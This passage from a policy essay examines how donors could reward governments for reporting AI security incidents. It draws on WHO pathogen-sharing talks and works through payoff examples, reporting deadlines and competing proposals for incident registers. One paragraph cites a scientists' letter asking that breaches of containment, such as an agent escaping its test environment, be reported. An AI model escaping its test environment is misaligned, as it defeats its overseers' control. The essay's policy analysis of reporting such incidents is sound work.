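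Another argument for open access is that manufacturers can get the sequences somewhere anyway. Pakistan replied that this is not the same as lawful and traceable access, and that "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The African Group proposes a "federated model" that would leave samples and data with countries or regions. Manufacturers would have to accept local access terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

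The dispute now also affects the duty to warn. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that many countries, especially developed ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen. Negotiators broadly agree on the steps that should follow a discovery, but not on whether to make them legally binding. That will depend on the benefits offered. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that cause smaller emergencies without promising health products during them. A delegate from a developing country said governments could not accept a duty to share on those terms.

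### What a promise of computing power would need

A doubtful promise has to be larger to have the same effect. In the earlier example where exposure was unlikely, a government needed a conditional benefit worth more than 55 to report. If it thinks the donor is only 50% likely to deliver, the donor has to promise more than 110. Making the promise more believable could therefore cost less than making it bigger.

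The pathogen talks suggest that the companies supplying the benefit should sign the terms in advance, along with the donor. An offer of chips "where available" would be weak, because a supplier could say that paying customers had taken them.

A donor could also buy cloud hours in advance and leave them with an independent trustee, which would release them when a government met the published conditions. This removes most of the doubt about delivery, but it ties up money that might never be used. Early access to new models is also hard to buy in advance because nobody knows what the next model will do.

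The benefits should cover the same events as the reporting duty. If a scheme asked governments to report near misses but provided benefits only after disasters, they could object as the delegate in Geneva did.

Contracts with users would work less well for AI than for vaccines. Once a warning about a new attack method has spread, anybody can use it to repair a system, and nobody can tell from the repaired system where the warning came from. A scheme would therefore have to pay for the report itself. Contracts would make more sense for material that investigators need to examine, such as a seized model. The government could keep the material in the country, as in the federated approach, and give access to named researchers who had accepted its terms.

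### Benefits that a government already has

A benefit that a government already has gives it a reason to report only if the donor can take it away. Members of a scheme might receive cloud hours and early model access for their cyber defenders every year, and lose both if an independent panel found that they had knowingly hidden an incident.

This works better when concealment is more likely to be proved. Suppose membership is worth 60 a year and the panel can prove concealment whenever it is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 0.3, the government in the earlier example needs another 25 before it will report. It would lose 90 from a suspension of a year and a half, so its expected loss is 27, which is just enough. If the chance is only 0.1, it needs another 55, and the suspension has to last more than nine years. Few governments would believe a threat to suspend them for that long, since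 the donor's own government would probably change in the meantime.

Proving that a state concealed an incident also requires evidence that its officials knew about it, so a ministry could protect its membership by not investigating. Halliday, Daborn and colleagues (2012), in *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, describe a similar problem with animal diseases that spread to people. In much of the developing world, authorities lack the data to tell who has failed to report, and penalties mostly damage relations with the people whose reports they need. Halliday and colleagues recommend rewarding small improvements instead. Their subjects are local health workers and livestock owners, who have less power than a ministry, but a failure to report is about as hard to prove in both cases.

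Membership could therefore also depend on steps that outsiders can check, such as staffing a contact point, requiring domestic firms to report incidents, and passing those reports on. These conditions would encourage governments to find more incidents, but would not prove that they share them.

The main drawback is that the donor pays even in years without incidents. Giving 40 states the use of 100 chips each would cost about $105 million a year at the price assumed earlier. Suspension would also remove defensive tools from a country that had just shown it needed them, so it should not apply to emergency help.

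### Payment for each incident

Paying for reports might make governments careless, since an incident would then bring in money, but the decision rule suggests that this danger is smaller than it looks for governments that would otherwise stay silent. In the case where exposure was unlikely, a silent government lost 15 on top of the damage from the incident. If offered a reward of 60, it reports. It then gains 90 from the reward and outside help but bears the reporting cost of 100, so it loses 10 on top of the damage. The reward reduces its total loss by only 5, which hardly weakens its reason to prevent the incident.

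The effect is much larger for a government that would have reported anyway. In the case with a 50% chance of exposure, the government lost 70 on top of the damage and reported without a reward. A reward of 60 reduces that loss to 10. A uniform payment therefore encourages carelessness most among governments that would have reported without it.

Some governments could even profit from an incident. For example, a government with little investment to lose might face a reporting cost of only 20. If a near miss did damage worth 10, a reward of 60 would leave it with a profit of 30. If it invented the near miss, it would make 40, and the claim would be hard to disprove when the model supposedly ran on a private computer. These numbers are hypothetical, and since no government appears to have received a reward for an AI report so far, nobody knows how common such behaviour would be.

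#### Aid tied to the response

The donor can reduce the temptation to invent or exaggerate incidents by giving only what the response requires. The 1996 vaccine scheme worked this way, since the vaccine was worth little to a country without an epidemic. For an AI incident, a donor might supply forensic specialists, replace infected servers, or pay for cloud hours to rebuild a hospital's systems and check other networks for the same weakness. A ministry could still exaggerate the number of damaged servers, but it would gain much less than from chips it could use for anything.

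For the same reason, this aid is a weaker inducement, especially for near misses. The spending also needs approval, which slows the response. A donor could provide the first help immediately and check larger requests afterwards.

Offering better model access for reports of more serious incidents also gives governments a reason to exaggerate severity. A flat benefit avoids this but over-rewards minor warnings. A donor that wants to give more for serious incidents could wait until independent investigators have judged the severity. For hosted models, the investigators could compare the claim with the provider's logs, but for local open-weight models they would need the seized equipment or a sample of the malicious software.

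The donor should not treat every mistaken claim as fraud. A government may honestly blame AI for an ordinary software failure, and if it loses its membership as a result, others will wait to report incidents until they are certain of the cause.

### Payment for late reports

A reward with no deadline can lead a government to keep an incident secret and claim the reward only if the secret is about to come out. Suppose the reward is 45, reporting costs 100, early help prevents 30 in harm, and the chance of exposure is 0.3. The table compares the government's expected losses, on top of the damage, assuming it always sees exposure coming in time to report and late help prevents no harm.

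| What the government does | Reward available at any time | Reward only for prompt reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports at once | 25 | 25 |
| Waits, and reports only if exposure is near | 16.5 | 30 |
| Never reports | 45 | 45 |

Without a deadline, the government does best to wait, even though the reward is large enough to make prompt reporting better than permanent silence. With a deadline, it does best to report at once. Offering even half the reward for late reports would undo the deadline's effect in this example, because waiting would then cost about 23. Governments sometimes do see exposure coming, as assumed here. Australian officials, for instance, knew that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before they did.

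The deadline has to start from an event that outsiders can date, such as the day the national contact point heard of the incident, though officials could still delay telling the contact point. It is also unclear how long the deadline should be. In the pathogen talks, some countries oppose notification within 24 hours because a new pathogen in a remote animal population may pose no immediate risk, and they want to assess it first. A ministry that has found strange activity on a server could make the same argument.

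The Australian government took nine days to inform its prime minister's office, so a poorer administration might often miss a 24-hour limit, and a government that misses a strict deadline has less reason to report at all. Three days for a short first notice, followed by a fuller account some weeks later, would be more realistic. First notices would contain mistakes, as OpenAI's first email to Australia apparently did, so the scheme would have to accept corrections without penalty.

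### Restrictions on states that report

If a supplier grants a country chips worth 60 for reporting and then refuses it other chips worth 60, the reward disappears. Halliday and colleagues argue that the rules on reporting human and animal disease do little about such losses. They cite estimates of $400 million for the Nipah virus in Malaysia and $50–120 billion for SARS worldwide, largely from lost trade and tourism and the destruction of animals. These figures cover whole outbreaks, so they overstate the cost of reporting alone.

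*Living Without an AI Kill Switch* presents the International Health Regulations as a way for countries to share outbreak information without fear of reprisal, though it concedes they are flawed. The travel bans on southern Africa in 2021 suggest this protection is weak.

A supplier of chips or models could make a firmer promise. For example, it could agree that for a year after a prompt report it would not impose new export limits, withdraw model access or apply sanctions because of that incident. It could still block the attacker's accounts, prosecute the people responsible and respond to an attack the reporting government had ordered.

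Suppliers usually give several reasons for a restriction, so one could refuse a chip licence on general security grounds and deny that the report had anything to do with it. One answer is for the supplier to deposit money or cloud hours with a trustee, which would automatically go to the reporting state if its access shrank within the year for any reason. This would protect the state without requiring it to prove motive, but it would make the promise more expensive, since the supplier would sometimes pay after tightening controls for unrelated reasons. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models would have triggered such payments.

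The supplier also gives up some safety. A report may reveal that a country cannot secure its computers, which is a legitimate reason to send it fewer chips. The supplier could keep the right to require better security for future deliveries, and could help pay for it. It cannot make promises on behalf of private investors, who may leave anyway.

### Who should receive the reports

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would create a place to send AI incident reports, though they have different senders and readers in mind.

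An article in *Foreign Policy*, in a Persian summary carried by Mehr News Agency, proposes an agreement on AI incidents similar to the one on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl. In 1986 a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before the Soviet government had explained what was happening. Months later the Soviet Union, the United States and other countries signed an agreement to notify states at risk from such accidents. The AI agreement would cover governments, developers and the large firms that supply computing power. Each would name someone to manage an incident and give the affected parties technical information. In the article's example, an agent whose model runs in a Gulf data centre attacks a French company, and France has to judge quickly whether it faces a crime, a test out of control or a foreign intelligence operation.

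This proposal fits non-frontier states best because the warning goes to the countries that need it and the cloud company also has a duty. But it relies on obligation rather than reward. The Soviet Union had already been exposed when it signed, and a government that expects to keep its incidents secret has less reason to accept the duty.

An open letter from scientists in October 2026 calls for AI developers to report breaches of containment, such as an agent escaping its test environment, to a new international body. UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* counted 350 signatories from 31 countries, and Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) later reported around 400. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the body would also help set security standards, and its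 incident register should eventually become public. Toby Walsh, an Australian signatory, compared the idea to independent investigations of air accidents.

A public register would have told Australia about its portal sooner if OpenAI had filed promptly. It would also make it riskier for a government to stay silent, because a company's report could expose the incident. But it would miss most incidents involving fine-tuned or open-weight models, because their operators are outside the leading companies. Publication could also deter governments from adding their own reports.

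Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) favour a system centred on the United Nations. They make the case in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a study they led for the World Internet Conference with a writing group from Chinese institutions. They argue that export controls make countries less able and less willing to take part in global AI governance. If so, any bargain would have to include access to chips. Their argument concerns governance in general, not incident reports, and it also serves China's interest in ending the controls. A UN body would give poorer states a seat, which most smaller groups don't, but it would probably take longer to agree on.

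| Proposal | Main senders | Main readers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification agreement | Governments, developers and cloud companies | Affected states | Little reason for a secretive state to join |
| International register | AI companies | The new body, later the public | Local and open-weight incidents |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Institutes in member countries | Other members | States without an institute |
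| Industry exchange | Participating firms | Affected customers and other firms | No guaranteed warning to governments |

Just Security proposes the network alongside notification agreements that need no new treaty body. The network would include China and commit its members to exchanging data within 24 to 48 hours when harm crosses a border. Cybersecurity Dive describes the industry exchange, a plan by an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organizations. The plan would give firms a set time, such as 72 hours, to notify customers.

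It may be better for reports to go to someone other than the donor. A small office could receive warnings in confidence, pass on the attack method, and certify to the donor that a government had met the conditions. The government would then reveal less to the state whose reaction it fears. But the donor would have to pay without seeing the whole file, which an American agency might refuse to do. The office should also be able to ask governments about rumours. Halliday and colleagues note that the World Organisation for Animal Health cannot respond to an outbreak until a member state officially reports it, so a government can block a response by staying silent. A different body should judge whether a government has concealed an incident, because governments will not confide in an office that might suspend them.

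### Who would pay

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Cloud hours offered as a reward would therefore come mostly from American data centres, regardless of who paid for them.

Rewarding reports need not be expensive. A scheme that rewarded 30 reports a year, each with the use of 100 chips for a year, would cost about $79 million, less than the $100 million the United States pledged in 2024 for AI capacity in developing countries. The use of 100 chips might attract Kenya but would matter little to the United Arab Emirates.

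American policy since then gives little reason to expect a generous multilateral offer. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO and stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that his September 2026 summit with Xi ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. The administration wants to sell American AI abroad, so it would probably accept a reporting clause in an export deal more readily than a grant to an international fund. Such a clause would reach only the countries that buy.

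China's public position is more favourable. At the World Health Assembly in May, it called existing arrangements for sharing pathogens inequitable and asked for rules with enough legal certainty. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also list its proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. But these are only statements, and China has much less computing power to give.

Chatham House (2026) describes the two countries as competing for technological supremacy, with room for limited coordination in narrow domains. Incident warnings might be narrow enough for such coordination, but large gifts of chips to states that either side hopes to win over probably are not.

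Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention a UN report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, but voluntary funding would leave a reporting government with the same uncertainty that developing countries are trying to remove from the pathogen annex. Richer non-frontier states may have more reason to make firm commitments, since they would receive the warnings and have no seat in the US-China channel. Ten of them could cover the $79 million for about $8 million each and buy the cloud hours commercially. They could not supply the newest models before release, so early access, which defenders might value most, would still depend on American developers and the US government's permission.
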